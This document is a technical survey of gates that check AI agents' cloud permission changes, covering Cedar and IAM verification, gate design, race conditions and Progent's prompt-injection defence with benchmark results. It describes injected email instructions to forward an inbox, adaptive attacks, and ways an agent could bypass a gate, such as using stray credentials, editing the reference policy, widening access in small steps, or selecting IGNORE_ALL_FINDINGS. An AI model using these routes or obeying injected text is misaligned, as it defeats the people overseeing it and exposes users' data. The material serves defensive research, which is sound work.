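IAM is older than Cedar, and AWS did not design it around a proof. Torlak describes Zelkova's translation as sound but not complete, and it has no machine-checked proof of either property. Confidence in the translation comes from years of heavy use and from tests, including the conformance tests that Barnett and colleagues ran on their combined model.

Years of use are better evidence that a checker rarely raises false alarms than that it rarely misses access it should flag. A customer whose harmless policy fails a check is likely to complain, but if a check wrongly passes a policy, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone misuses the access.

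The engine that enforces IAM policies now has a stronger guarantee than Cedar's. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon spent four years rewriting the engine in Dafny. The team proved that the new code matches a formal specification, then translated the code into Java with a compiler that they tested but did not prove correct. Before the 2024 launch, they ran the old and new engines side by side on live requests. They found seven mismatches, all caused by errors or gaps in the specification. In one, the specification had dropped milliseconds from dates, which could change a decision. The final version agreed with the old engine on 10¹⁵ requests.

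| What the team relies on | Cedar | IAM |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the language | Lean model, with proofs of basic rules | Dafny specification for the engine, separate encoding in Zelkova |
| Translation into logic | proof of soundness and completeness | tests and years of use |
| Solver | trusted | trusted |
| Match between model and engine | daily random tests | proof, plus comparison on live requests |

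So Cedar's translation is proved and its engine is tested, while the reverse is true for IAM. A gate for an AWS account has to work with IAM. Torlak believes that SymCert's approach would work for Zelkova too, and the Dafny specification would be a natural place to start because a proof already ties it to the engine's code. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) also announced formal verification for CEL, the company's expression language, partly because AI agents now write policies.

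### Correct answers to the wrong question

Even a checker that has been proved sound can let through unwanted access if the gate calls it incorrectly. `verifyImplies` takes two sets of policies, and to test for new access, the gate has to pass the new set first. If a programmer swaps the two sets, the call checks whether the new policies still allow everything the old ones did. An edit that lets the report job read every file in the application would then pass.

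A gate can also check a property that is sensible but too narrow. In an example from AWS's announcement, a photo-sharing application has one policy that lets people view and comment on their own photos, and on other people's image files unless those are private. A developer splits it into three simpler policies: a permit for owners, a permit for image files and a forbid for private files. The forbid overrides both permits, so owners can no longer see their own private photos.

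Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is less permissive. A gate that checked only for new access would correctly find none and let the change through, and the owners would lose access to their photos. Running `verifyImplies` a second time with the sets reversed would catch the mistake. AWS's corrected version attaches the exception for private files only to the second permit, and the tool proves it equivalent to the original.

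## Placing the check between proposal and execution

A correct check gives no protection if the agent can change permissions without it, or can make a different change from the one that the gate examined. A working gate therefore covers the whole path from the proposal to the edit in IAM:

1. The agent submits a proposal. It holds no credential that can change permissions.
2. The gate works out every policy that would be in force if the proposal took effect.
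3. The gate runs the checks on the result.
4. The gate accepts the change, refuses it or sends it to a person.
5. A separate component, which does hold the credential, makes exactly the change that the gate accepted.

### Candidates A and C in the gate

The agent repairing the report job can read the role's policies but cannot write them, so it submits Candidate A to the gate as the new text of the role's policy. The gate reads the role's current policies from IAM, makes the edit on a copy, and prepares the merged "before" and "after" documents. It does not let the agent supply the "before" document, because if the agent supplied a broader policy than the one in force, even by mistake, new access would look like access the role already had.

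Candidate A passes because it stays within the reference policy for `reports/*` and still allows the 2025 and 2026 files. The gate can accept it at once or, if the team wants to see every expansion, send it to a person. Once the candidate is approved, the gate writes an approval record with an expiry time, the version of the reference policy, and a hash of each document (a short fingerprint computed from the text). The executing component checks the record, reads the role's policies again, writes the new text, and reads it back.

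Candidate C fails at the third step because it allows access to `customers/emails.csv`. The gate rejects C and returns the failed check and the file to the agent.

A refusal could also go to a person. *Sapien* (2026), a system that blocks an agent's tool calls when they fall outside the user's task, returns refusals to the agent, because sending each one to the user would shift the work of enforcement onto them. The content of the refusal then matters a great deal. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 1,839 refusals in situations where no retry was safe. The models retried 48.2 per cent of the time when the message reported only that a version number had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried 1.6 per cent of the time when it named the failed condition and the current value. Larger models may behave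 differently, but writing a specific message takes the gate almost no extra work.

A specific message also helps an agent find gaps in the limits by trial and error. The gate should cap attempts and then send the task to a person.

### Four designs by the same two authors

Jun He and Deying Yu of OpenKedge.io published four papers in 2026 that together cover most of these steps. In *OpenKedge*, agents submit proposals instead of calling the cloud directly, and the system checks each proposal against rules written in Cedar. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* turns each proposal into an "execution contract", which states the operation, its target and how to undo it, and signs a certificate for each contract it accepts. *Sovereign Execution Broker* describes the component that verifies the certificate and makes the change. *KedgeFlow* adds single-use permissions.

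SAB decides how closely to examine a contract by computing a risk score:

```
score = a × blast radius  + b × privilege expansion
      + c × data sensitivity + d × irreversibility
      + e × uncertainty
```

Engineers choose the weights by replaying past incidents. Low-risk contracts only have to satisfy written rules. Riskier ones also need votes from several validators, which can be language models, and the riskiest need human signatures as well. SAB prohibits some actions outright, such as deleting audit logs.

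He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 contracts labelled by three engineers, running the full set five times for 2,500 attempts. It chose the same level of scrutiny as the engineers 96.8 per cent of the time and needed 68.2 per cent fewer human approvals than a process in which people approve everything. The rate of unsafe admissions was 0.4 per cent, but an agent that can resubmit freely gets many chances at such an error. The figures are weak evidence about edits to IAM policies because the prototype ran on one workstation with simulated targets, and the infrastructure contracts covered changes such as firewall rules, restarts and new credentials.

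The OpenKedge prototype processed 10,000 simultaneous proposals, evaluated the rules in 11 milliseconds on average, and gave identical results when rerun. In two simulated cloud incidents, it stopped an agent from deleting a server that other systems needed and from shrinking a busy cluster. People had written the rules that caught both mistakes, and He and Yu list this dependence on human foresight as a limitation.

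| | SAB and the broker | OpenKedge | KedgeFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it judges a change | rules, risk score, validators' votes, sometimes people | rules, with trust scores for agents | leaves this to another component |
| How it ties execution to approval | signed certificate, exact match | credential limited by action, resource and time | signed permission, exact match, single use |
| What the proofs cover | no change without a valid certificate | recorded state contains only approved changes | single use, and a permission behind every request sent |

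None of these proofs concerns what a policy allows. SAB can accept a formal proof as one piece of evidence, and the solver's comparison could serve as such evidence. It would replace an estimate of "privilege expansion" with a definite answer, but it could not provide the term for data sensitivity.

Oracle has published a conceptual design that uses formal analysis earlier, to look for conflicts and missing cases in the operational rules before deployment. A simple engine then allows or denies each action. Oracle gives no measurements and notes that the result depends on the accuracy of the facts supplied to the engine.

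### Other routes to the same change

An agent without permission to edit policies may still find a developer's key in its environment or be able to start a deployment job that has that permission. He and Yu list shell credentials, remote sessions, subagents, administrative tools and inherited tokens among the routes a team has to find and restrict. A check built into the agent's own software does not block any of these routes.

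The usual response is to deny permission changes to everyone except the executing component. On AWS, He and Yu's broker relies on service control policies that deny high-risk operations unless the request comes from the broker's role or a session the broker issued. On Kubernetes, agents have no right to create, update or delete protected resources, and the server rejects any such change that lacks the broker's mark. For the report job's account, the denied operations should include those that change access without editing a policy, such as attaching an existing policy or passing a role, because an agent could use any operation missing from the list to bypass the check.

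KedgeFlow's tests provide little evidence that such a boundary holds in a real account. All three direct routes to a mock target were blocked, but the tests could not rule out that someone else held a working credential.

Emergency credentials for people are a deliberate exception, so the agent must not have access to them. The executing component is an attractive target because whoever controls it can change any permission, so it should be small and should not use a language model.

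### Executing exactly what the gate approved

An agent could get approval for Candidate A and then ask the executing component to apply Candidate C. A short-lived credential is not enough to prevent this. OpenKedge gives the agent a credential limited to one action on one resource for a short time. This works well for deleting a particular server, but an agent with a credential to write the report job's policy can write any text into it, including Candidate C.

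The broker and KedgeFlow avoid this problem by comparing the full content of each request with the approved version. The broker passes requests through a proxy when IAM cannot enforce a restriction on their content. In He and Yu's tests of nine kinds of fault, with 1,000 cases of each, the broker rejected every altered, uncertified or outdated request. The broker was built to reject these faults, so the tests are evidence that the code works as designed, but they do not show whether the design covers every fault.

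Reusing an old approval can be just as harmful. Suppose the team applies A in January but withdraws access to the 2026 files in March, after someone stores salary data there. If the January approval still works, the agent can restore access without a new check. Approvals should therefore expire and work only once.

KedgeFlow enforces single use of each permission with a shared record that the gateway marks as used before it sends a request. In a test by He and Yu, 32 or 128 clients competed for each of 82 permissions, and exactly one of the 6,560 attempts succeeded per permission. Their written proof that single use always holds assumes that the shared store never reverts to an earlier state. The implementation passed all 58 tests, which ran on one machine with a mock target. In one of them, a deliberately permissive policy approved a harmful action, and KedgeFlow carried it out exactly as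 approved.

The executing component may also send the edit to IAM and get no reply, in which case the edit may or may not have taken effect. Sending it again could overwrite a change that someone made in the meantime. KedgeFlow marks the outcome as unknown, still counts the permission as used, and waits for evidence. For a policy edit, the component can get that evidence by comparing the role's current policy with the approved text.

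### Changes between the check and the edit

Suppose Candidate A waits overnight for a reviewer. That evening, a security engineer finds customer names in the December 2025 reports and removes the job's access to them. Candidate A still contains `reports/2025/*`, so applying it the next morning would restore that access. The check was correct for the policies the gate read, but those policies have since changed.

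One response is to refuse the edit if anything has changed since the check. Another is to test again whether the edit is safe. Zheng and colleagues compared several such guards on 16 kinds of operation in a database, including granting and revoking roles. They made another program change the data at the worst possible moment, sometimes harmlessly and sometimes not:

| Guard | Harmless changes that blocked the edit | Unsafe edits, as a share of all trials |
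|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45.5% |
| Refuse if anything in the system changed | 100% | 0% |
| Refuse if the record to be edited changed | 80% | 0% |
| Recheck the safety conditions during the edit | 0% | 0% |
| Check authorisation in a separate system, then edit | 0% | 9.1% |

Rechecking the conditions protects only against hazards the conditions mention, although it seems to be the best option. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions did not mention, such as a role grant whose approval had expired after the agent read it. The recheck missed all five. The two guards that look for changes caught three and missed the two in which the relevant change was in another table.

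A gate can combine the two approaches. If nothing it read has changed, it lets the proposed change execute. Otherwise it reruns the solver, which usually takes a fraction of a second. In the overnight example, the gate has to compare A with the policy now in force as well as with the reference policy, because the December files lie within `reports/*` and the reference comparison alone would not catch them. The comparison with the current policy shows that A would add access to the December files as well as the 2026 files, which is more than the reviewer approved. The gate should then return A to the agent for a new version.

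The phrase "nothing that it read" must cover every input to the check, including group memberships and other roles in a possible chain. The gate must also record the versions itself. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the version number the model wrote in its proposal, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe edits, compared with none when the system recorded the number. One model, Phi-4-mini, gave the wrong number in 43.7 per cent of its proposals.

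Another change can still occur in the short gap between the last check and the edit. A database can prevent this by testing the condition and writing the data in a single operation. `PutRolePolicy`, the IAM operation that writes a policy into a role, can't do this because it accepts the new text but no condition on the old text. The risk is small if nobody deliberately times a change to fall in the gap. With randomly timed changes, the guard in the last row of the table allowed unsafe edits in at most 0.5 per cent of attempts. If every permission change goes through the gate, the gate can keep other changes out of the gap by handling them one at a time.

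Making changes one at a time would be slow for infrastructure in general. Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver, which plans changes in parallel, then rechecks them against the current state and locks only the resources involved. In a trial of six Azure operations, CloudWeaver took 25.6 seconds, while running them one at a time took 33.0 seconds. Running them without coordination took 18.3 seconds, but one operation failed. Permission changes are rare enough in most accounts that a queue should be acceptable. A queue is also safer, because a chain of access can include roles that don't appear in either of two simultaneous proposals.

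### When the check has no answer

The gate cannot count an "unknown" result as a pass, but it can retry with a longer time limit or ask the agent for a simpler policy, such as one with fewer wildcards in the middle of names. If neither works, it can refuse the change or send it to a person, marked as undecided. A gate built on AWS's checks can't add that label from the result alone, because the checks return `FAIL` for undecided cases as well as actual failures.

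If every case the solver can't decide goes to a person, an agent could bypass the solver by writing a convoluted policy, and would then have to convince only a busy reviewer. Refusing the change is therefore the better default when the agent could have written a simpler policy.

The same rule applies when information is missing, such as a policy in another company's account. He and Yu's broker refuses a change if it cannot read the target's current state or has had no contact for five seconds with the service that withdraws approvals.

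### Moving the limit, or creeping up to it

If the agent can edit the reference policy, it can make Candidate C pass by adding the rest of the bucket to that policy. An agent told to make a failing check pass may do this without bad intent, treating the reference policy as one more file to fix.

The reference policy should therefore be stored where the agent cannot write to it, and a person should approve every change to it. AWS's sample pipeline keeps the policy in a storage bucket outside the code repository. The commands that run the checks are also outside the repository, so an agent cannot delete them by editing the code. But if the agent has permission to write to every bucket in the account, it can still replace the reference policy.

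For further protection, SAB's certificates name the version of the rules that applied, and the broker rejects a certificate if that version is no longer current. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to the agent's definition, which a policy engine hashes at the start of each task to detect whether anyone, including the agent, has altered it. The hash does not show whether a change was wise, so it cannot stop an authorised person from loosening the limit too far.

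An agent can also reach a forbidden result in small steps. He and Yu describe a firewall opening, an expanded role, a software rollback and a log export that each seem reasonable but together expose data. According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, access restrictions alone cannot enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps. For permissions, the account's current policies show much of that history. If one edit lets the report job create functions and a later one lets it pass roles, the "after" document for the later edit contains both permissions. A gate that checks the whole result against a fixed limit, including the ways permissions can be chained, will catch the combination.

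A gate that looks only at the size of each change will not catch access that expands in small steps. An agent might ask for the 2019 reports one week and the 2020 reports the next. Each request is small, but after a few months the team has approved Candidate B one folder at a time. The gate can counter this by also comparing each proposal with the policy from the last full review.

### Deployment pipelines

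Teams that define their cloud in code already have a place for the check in their deployment pipeline, the series of automatic steps that takes a change from the code repository to the cloud. In AWS's sample pipeline, a pull request (a proposal to change the shared code) triggers two checks. One compares the new policy with the reference policy, and the other looks for operations listed as sensitive. If either check fails, the pipeline posts the result as a comment on the pull request. It deploys the merged code only if both pass.

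A free command-line tool from AWS checks the policies in templates written in CloudFormation, AWS's format for infrastructure code, and stops the deployment if it finds a problem. AWS has a similar tool for Terraform and also offers the checks in the VS Code editor. The editor checks give an agent quick feedback while it drafts a policy, but they are not a gate, because the agent can skip them.

Terraform can separate approval from execution. It saves its plan to a file, the gate checks the file, and a second command carries out the plan. HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, says this guarantees that the changes match the approved ones, even if the command runs later or on another machine. However, according to HashiCorp's *terraform apply command*, Terraform treats any saved plan it is given as approved, even if the plan deletes resources. The pipeline must therefore ensure that Terraform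 receives the same file the gate checked.

Terraform also rejects a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was created. An answer in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that the plan contains a serial number that must match the one in the latest record. But an engineer who edits a role by hand in the AWS console doesn't update Terraform's record, so the numbers still match. HashiCorp recommends that teams skipping the confirmation step make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform.

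Some values, such as the generated name of a new bucket, do not exist until deployment. If the name appears in an allow statement, the gate can replace it with a wildcard, which overstates the access. If it appears in a deny statement, the gate has to ignore that statement, because a wildcard there would understate the access. Both choices keep the check of the new policy sound but cause some false alarms.

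### Delay, fatigue and urgent repairs

The automatic steps add little delay. In He and Yu's tests, the broker added 137 milliseconds to a typical AWS change, including 85 to read the target's current state and 47 to create a temporary credential. The paper's text also gives 105 milliseconds for the credential, but only the lower figure fits the total. Even with the solver's time added, the report job would wait less than a second.

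Waiting for a person can take hours, and AWS presents slow manual reviews as the main reason for its checks. It suggests that teams approve conforming policies automatically and spend their time on the rest. The time saved depends on how often the checks raise false alarms. The broker's strictest setting, which refuses a change if the target has been altered at all, rejected 4.2 per cent of requests in a simulated workload. The rate can be far higher in a busy system. In one of Zheng and colleagues' timed tests, a rule that refused any attempt after the record had changed blocked 4.8 per cent of attempts unnecessarily when few of the other changes were harmless, and 45.5 per cent when most were.

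SAB tries to discourage reviewers from approving changes unread by showing them the contract and the evidence instead of the agent's reasoning, and by tracking patterns in their approvals. He and Yu concede that people under pressure may still approve careless changes. Reducing the number of requests would probably help more than improving the form.

Some permission changes are too urgent to wait for a reviewer, such as restoring a payment system's access to its database. An outage of the gate also blocks every repair that needs a permission change. To prepare for outages, He and Yu suggest running several copies of the broker and adding a separate emergency path for people, who sign an override that raises an alert and goes into a permanent log. In the SAB paper, He and Yu warn that bypassing the gate altogether loses the record of who approved what. They prefer to send emergency changes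 through the gate with a narrow scope, a short lifetime and a compulsory review afterwards.

A team can prepare for this by writing a wider reference policy for emergencies, which a person on call can activate. An agent's repair would then take effect at once if it stayed within that policy. The new permission should include a condition that ends it after a set time, such as 12 hours, so that it expires even if nobody removes it. The next day, the gate can delete the expired statement and compare the role's policies with those from before the emergency. If the solver finds the two versions equivalent, the repair has left no extra access in the role's policies.

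## Agents that rewrite their own tool permissions

An agent that edits other programs' permissions also has its own, which determine the tools it can call and the arguments it can pass to them. A fixed policy works poorly because each task needs different tools, and the agent often discovers which ones only partway through. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model rewrite the agent's policy during the task and uses a solver to decide which rewrites need approval.

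Progent is meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. It assumes that the user is honest and that an attacker may have written anything a tool returns.

### The policy and the update loop

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments, such as allowing messages only to `alice`. An ordinary program applies the rules without using a language model. When the program blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can continue with the task.

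For a tool `t` and argument values `v`, the formula has the same form as the one for an IAM policy:

```
allowed(t, v) =  no forbid rule for t matches v
                 and some allow rule for t matches v
```

Progent also compares two versions in the same way. It uses the solver Z3 to check, one tool at a time, whether `allowed_new(t, v)` implies `allowed_old(t, v)` for all argument values. If the implication holds for every tool, the change is a narrowing. Otherwise it is an expansion.

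The policy changes in a loop:

1. Before the agent starts, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. The agent makes a tool call, and Progent checks it against the current policy.
3. The policy-writing model looks at the call, but not at its result, and decides whether the policy might need an update.
4. If so, the model reads the result and writes a new policy.
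5. The solver compares the two versions. A narrowing takes effect at once, and an expansion waits for approval.

Because the third step hides the result, text planted in it cannot influence whether an update takes place. The planted text can still influence what the update contains, so the fifth step does not rely on the model.

If `A(P)` is the set of calls that policy `P` allows, the policies between two approvals satisfy:

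```
A(P0) ⊇ A(P1) ⊇ A(P2) ⊇ ...
```

Each set contains the next, so the set of allowed calls cannot grow until someone approves an expansion. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. It follows from the fifth step and holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. But it does not limit the first policy or what an approver accepts.

### An email and a Slack message

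In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week". The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the latest emails in the inbox, which the agent should send to the user on Slack. One of those emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

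| What the agent has just read | Proposed change to the policy | Solver's verdict | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's list of tasks | allow reading emails, looking up the Slack account and sending Slack messages | expansion | waits for approval |
| The user's Slack name, `alice` | allow Slack messages only to `alice` | narrowing | takes effect at once |
| The recent emails, including the attacker's | none, if the model sees through the attack | narrowing | nothing changes |
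| The same emails | allow `send_email`, if the attack fools the model | expansion | waits for approval |

For the second row, the solver looks for a Slack message that the new rule allows and the old one does not. It finds none, because the old rule allowed messages to anyone. For the last row, it can find a solution, because the new rule allows an email to the attacker and the old one does not. If the approver accepts the first expansion and refuses the last, the agent can post the summary but cannot forward the inbox.

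The solver returns the same verdict for the useful expansion and the harmful one, and both originate in an email, so the approver has to tell them apart. That is easy in this example because forwarding the inbox isn't on Alice's list. It would be harder if the list included emailing the summary to a colleague and the attacker supplied a plausible address.

### What the headline results measure

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two prompt-injection benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack, travel booking and office work, and ASB covers ten kinds of agent and five styles of attack. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on ASB. Agents completed about as many of their users' tasks as before.

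In those runs, every expansion was approved automatically to imitate a careless user, so updates took effect whatever the solver's verdict. The results are evidence that GPT-4o wrote good policies for these tasks, but they don't measure the approval step.

Shi and colleagues also ran AgentDojo with other settings, which do separate the parts:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
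| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates, with every expansion refused | slightly below 1.0% |
| A careful reviewer checks the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The first policy accounts for almost all of the improvement. Approving every expansion still worked better than making no updates, presumably because the narrowings removed calls that attacks needed. The approval step could therefore add at most one percentage point. The careful reviewer is also a best case, since Shi and colleagues assumed someone who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject any expansion that added an attacker's address.

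Only 6 per cent of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do, but AgentDojo's tasks require few expansions. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan because of something it reads. Alice's to-do list would be such a task, and a setting that refused every expansion would leave it unfinished. The 6 per cent is also a share of updates, so it does not directly give the number of interruptions per task.

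On ASB, most of the attacks that got through used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. No attack succeeded against the rules they wrote by hand using that knowledge.

### Newer models and attackers who adapt

A defence that does well against a fixed set of attacks can fail once attackers adapt to it. Shi and colleagues tried three kinds of adaptive attack, some aimed at the policy-writing model, again with every permission expansion approved. The attack success rate rose only slightly.

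An independent test supports this. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, used a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds, guided only by how often the previous versions had worked. They ran three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks on five models:

| Agent's model | Adaptive attacks, no defence | Fixed attacks, Progent | Adaptive attacks, Progent | Tasks completed without attacks: no defence → Progent |
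|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 66.7% → 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 1.5% | 3.6% | 63.2% → 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.5% | 2.8% | 4.6% | 89.5% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 77.2% → 73.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 70.2% → 63.2% |

Adapting the attacks to Progent made them only slightly more successful. A determined attacker might do better, because Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against a cheaper policy-writing model than the one in the final test. The newer models also resist many attacks without Progent, which leaves fewer for it to block.

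With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Progent, adaptive attacks succeeded more often than they did overall when the user left the choice of action to a document, as with Alice's list. They succeeded in 5 of these 24 cases and in 13 of the other 365. The numbers are small, and the other four models did not show such a large gap. Still, these tasks deserve a larger test because they require a policy to expand in response to something the agent has read.

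In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) reran part of AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both agent and policy writer. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and an attack aimed at the policy writer succeeded only 2.6 per cent of the time. That attack may have been weak, because the disguise meant to fool the policy writer may also have made the agent less likely to obey. With Progent, each task took about 15 times as many model calls, and the share of tasks that the agent completed while under attack fell from 45 to 27 per cent.

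*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks in a comparison that used hand-written Progent policies. This is evidence that the program enforcing the policies works, but the comparison did not test the model that would normally write them.

### When narrowing goes too far

AgentDyn, the benchmark by Li, Wen and colleagues, has longer tasks than AgentDojo. Agents choose from 33 tools on average instead of 20, and every task forces them to revise their plans. Legitimate instructions also appear in the text they read, such as a request to log in before paying. Progent kept attacks rare here as well, at 1.7 per cent with GPT-4o compared with 37.8 per cent without it. But the agents could no longer do most of their work, even when nobody attacked them:

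| Agent's model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.7% | 28.3% |

According to Li, Wen and colleagues, Progent's policy writer struggles to choose the right permissions from a large set of tools, and its errors accumulate until the policy blocks almost everything useful. They cite Progent under an earlier title, so they may have tested an earlier version, but Ma and colleagues found a similar collapse in usefulness when they later ran Progent on AgentDyn.

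Progent treats narrowing as safe because it cannot give an attacker new permissions. But narrowing can remove a tool call that the agent will need later, and restoring it counts as an expansion. Progent automatically lowers the upper limit on permissions and has no lower limit, so one careless narrowing can end a task. A low attack success rate is also less impressive if the agent can barely act.

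A gate that lets agents narrow cloud permissions without approval but requires approval to expand them has the same weakness, unless it also checks each change against the list of access that must keep working.

The other half of the rule would send Candidates A, B and C to a person for approval. Shi and colleagues reduce such requests by letting users turn on automatic approval of expansions for specific tools they trust. A reference policy can likewise reduce the number of requests a gate sends to a person.

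Progent could not replace the gate in this case. Its rules test the arguments of a tool call, and the text of a proposed IAM policy is a single argument. A Progent rule could restrict the agent to proposals for the role `report-job`, but distinguishing A from C requires a model of what the policy allows.

### Harm that the solver does not flag

Some attacks work without expanding the agent's permissions. In the email example, an attacker could plant a false claim or a dangerous link for the agent to include in its summary. The Slack message would still go to `alice`, so the policy would allow it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent checks a call's arguments without tracking where their content came from. Shi and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope. They also removed from AgentDojo two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel.

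A first policy that is too broad causes a similar problem. If a user writes "deal with my emails", the model might allow `send_email` to any address. Forwarding the inbox to an attacker would then require no policy change, so the solver would have nothing to flag. In the automatic settings, nobody reviews the first policy. The model may fix it later by narrowing it, but only if it notices that the policy is too broad before an attacker exploits it.

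Progent adds a second layer of fixed rules, written by people, that override the model's policy. If these rules forbid emails to addresses outside the company, no later update to that policy can allow them. Shi and colleagues state a stronger guarantee, that the two layers together never allow more than the fixed rules allow on their own. Their procedure does not ensure this, because when no fixed rule covers a call, the model's policy decides and may allow it. The fixed layer therefore blocks only the calls that people thought to forbid, like a deny list in IAM.

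The approval step only protects against harmful expansions if the approver rejects them. If the approver always agrees, an attacker who fools the policy writer gets the expansion, and monotonic confinement still holds because each expansion was approved. The low attack rates in the automatic runs suggest that GPT-4o was hard to fool. None of these experiments measured how ordinary users decide on requests for more access that interrupt their work.

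### AWS's gateway for agents

*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release of a related AWS product on 3 March. AgentCore is AWS's platform for running agents, and its gateway sits between an agent and the tools it calls over MCP. Once a team attaches a set of policies, the gateway blocks every call that no policy permits. The policies are written in Cedar, a language that limits what a policy can express so that formal analysis is possible. Teams can write them directly or have a language model draft them from plain English.

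In one example from AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, an online shop's policy permits a bulk discount only for platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a sign-in token that the model cannot alter, while the number of items comes from the model's own tool call. The gateway also omits a tool from the agent's list if the policies would always block it, so the model doesn't waste effort on it.

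The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. According to AWS, it has two modes. `ENFORCE` blocks calls that the policies don't allow, and `LOG_ONLY` only records them, which is useful for testing new rules but gives no protection.

Unlike Progent, AgentCore does not rewrite policies as a task unfolds, but its policies can still depend on earlier steps. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, teams can also write policies in a language called Dogwood, which can require approval before a transfer or keep a session's spending under a budget. The policy stays the same, and the session's history determines what it allows.

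### What "overly permissive" means

When someone creates an AgentCore policy, the service checks it against a schema derived from the gateway's tools and then runs Cedar's analysis. AWS's *class PolicyValidationMode* lists two ways of handling the results. `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, the default, rejects the policy if the checks find any problem, and `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` creates it anyway.

One possible finding is that a policy is "overly permissive", which AWS describes as always allowing a given action, whatever the circumstances. This test is much narrower than checking whether a policy grants more than it should. In AWS's example, a policy permits a bulk discount if the order is for at least 100 items, or for fewer than 100, or if the customer is platinum. The first two conditions cover every order, so the policy always permits the discount.

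A policy passes this test if it refuses even one request for an action. Suppose a developer means to permit refunds below $500 but types `refundAmount < 5000000`. The policy would still refuse a refund of $5 million, so it does not always allow refunds, and it passes. A sample policy on AWS's reference page permits every action on the gateway for every user who is not suspended. By the same reasoning, it would pass too, because it does not permit requests from suspended users.

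The test can also flag a correct policy. For example, a shop may want everyone to be able to look up its opening hours, so its policy always allows that action. If the finding blocks the policy, the quick workaround is to use `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, which also suppresses every other finding about that policy.

Other checks look for policies that can never take effect, such as a refund policy that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum when it should require only one. The service also analyses policies together when a team attaches them to a gateway. AWS describes one policy that permits gold customers' refunds below $100 and another that forbids gold and platinum customers' refunds below $500. The analysis shows that the second cancels the first, so the team doesn't have to work out why refunds fail. Neither mistake gives anyone extra access.

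Comparing the old policies with the new ones would catch the mistyped refund limit. AWS shows such a comparison for a policy that allows a bulk discount except on limited-edition products. An edit adds "and the quantity exceeds 200" to the exception. This makes the policy more permissive even though it adds a condition, because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. Cedar's analysis reports "more permissive" for discounts and "equivalent" for refunds.

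AWS's open-source Cedar Analysis tool can run this comparison. AWS says AgentCore's built-in checks look for logical errors, and an expansion of permissions is not a logical error. A team that wants to apply Progent's rule to its AgentCore policies therefore has to run the comparison itself before creating or updating a policy, and hold any expansion until someone approves it.

The team also has to control who can create policies. AWS's *BedrockAgentCoreControl / Client / create_policy* lists the validation mode as a request parameter, so whoever creates a policy also chooses whether validation findings block it. An agent with the IAM permission to make that request could write itself a broader policy and select `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`.

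## Sensitive data and purpose, which policies do not describe

A sound check on every permission change can still approve access that nobody should have. Suppose the company behind the report job also runs a clinic for its staff, and in 2024 someone saved a list of patients as `reports/2024/patients.csv`. Candidate B lets the job read every file under `reports/`, including this one. It still passes the comparison with the reference policy, because the team that set `reports/*` as the limit assumed the folder held only sales reports.

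The solver's result is correct for Candidate B's formula, which requires a file's name to start with `reports/` but doesn't describe the file's contents. The rest of the name doesn't affect the result either. AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* lists tests for new access, specified access and public access, none of which takes a file's contents as input.

Measuring the size of the change doesn't help either, because Quacky's count of newly allowed names is the same whether or not the patient list exists. A reviewer might recognise the file's name in a counterexample, but the solver can return any name under `reports/`, so it is unlikely to return that one.

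### Adding labels to the formula

The main remedy is to record sensitivity where a policy can refer to it. S3 files can have key-value tags. AWS's *Tagging your objects* gives the example `Classification=PHI`, for protected health information. A policy can test a file's tags with the condition key `s3:ExistingObjectTag`, according to AWS's *Tagging and access control policies*. The formula then represents the tag like any other condition key, with one variable for its value and another for whether it is present.
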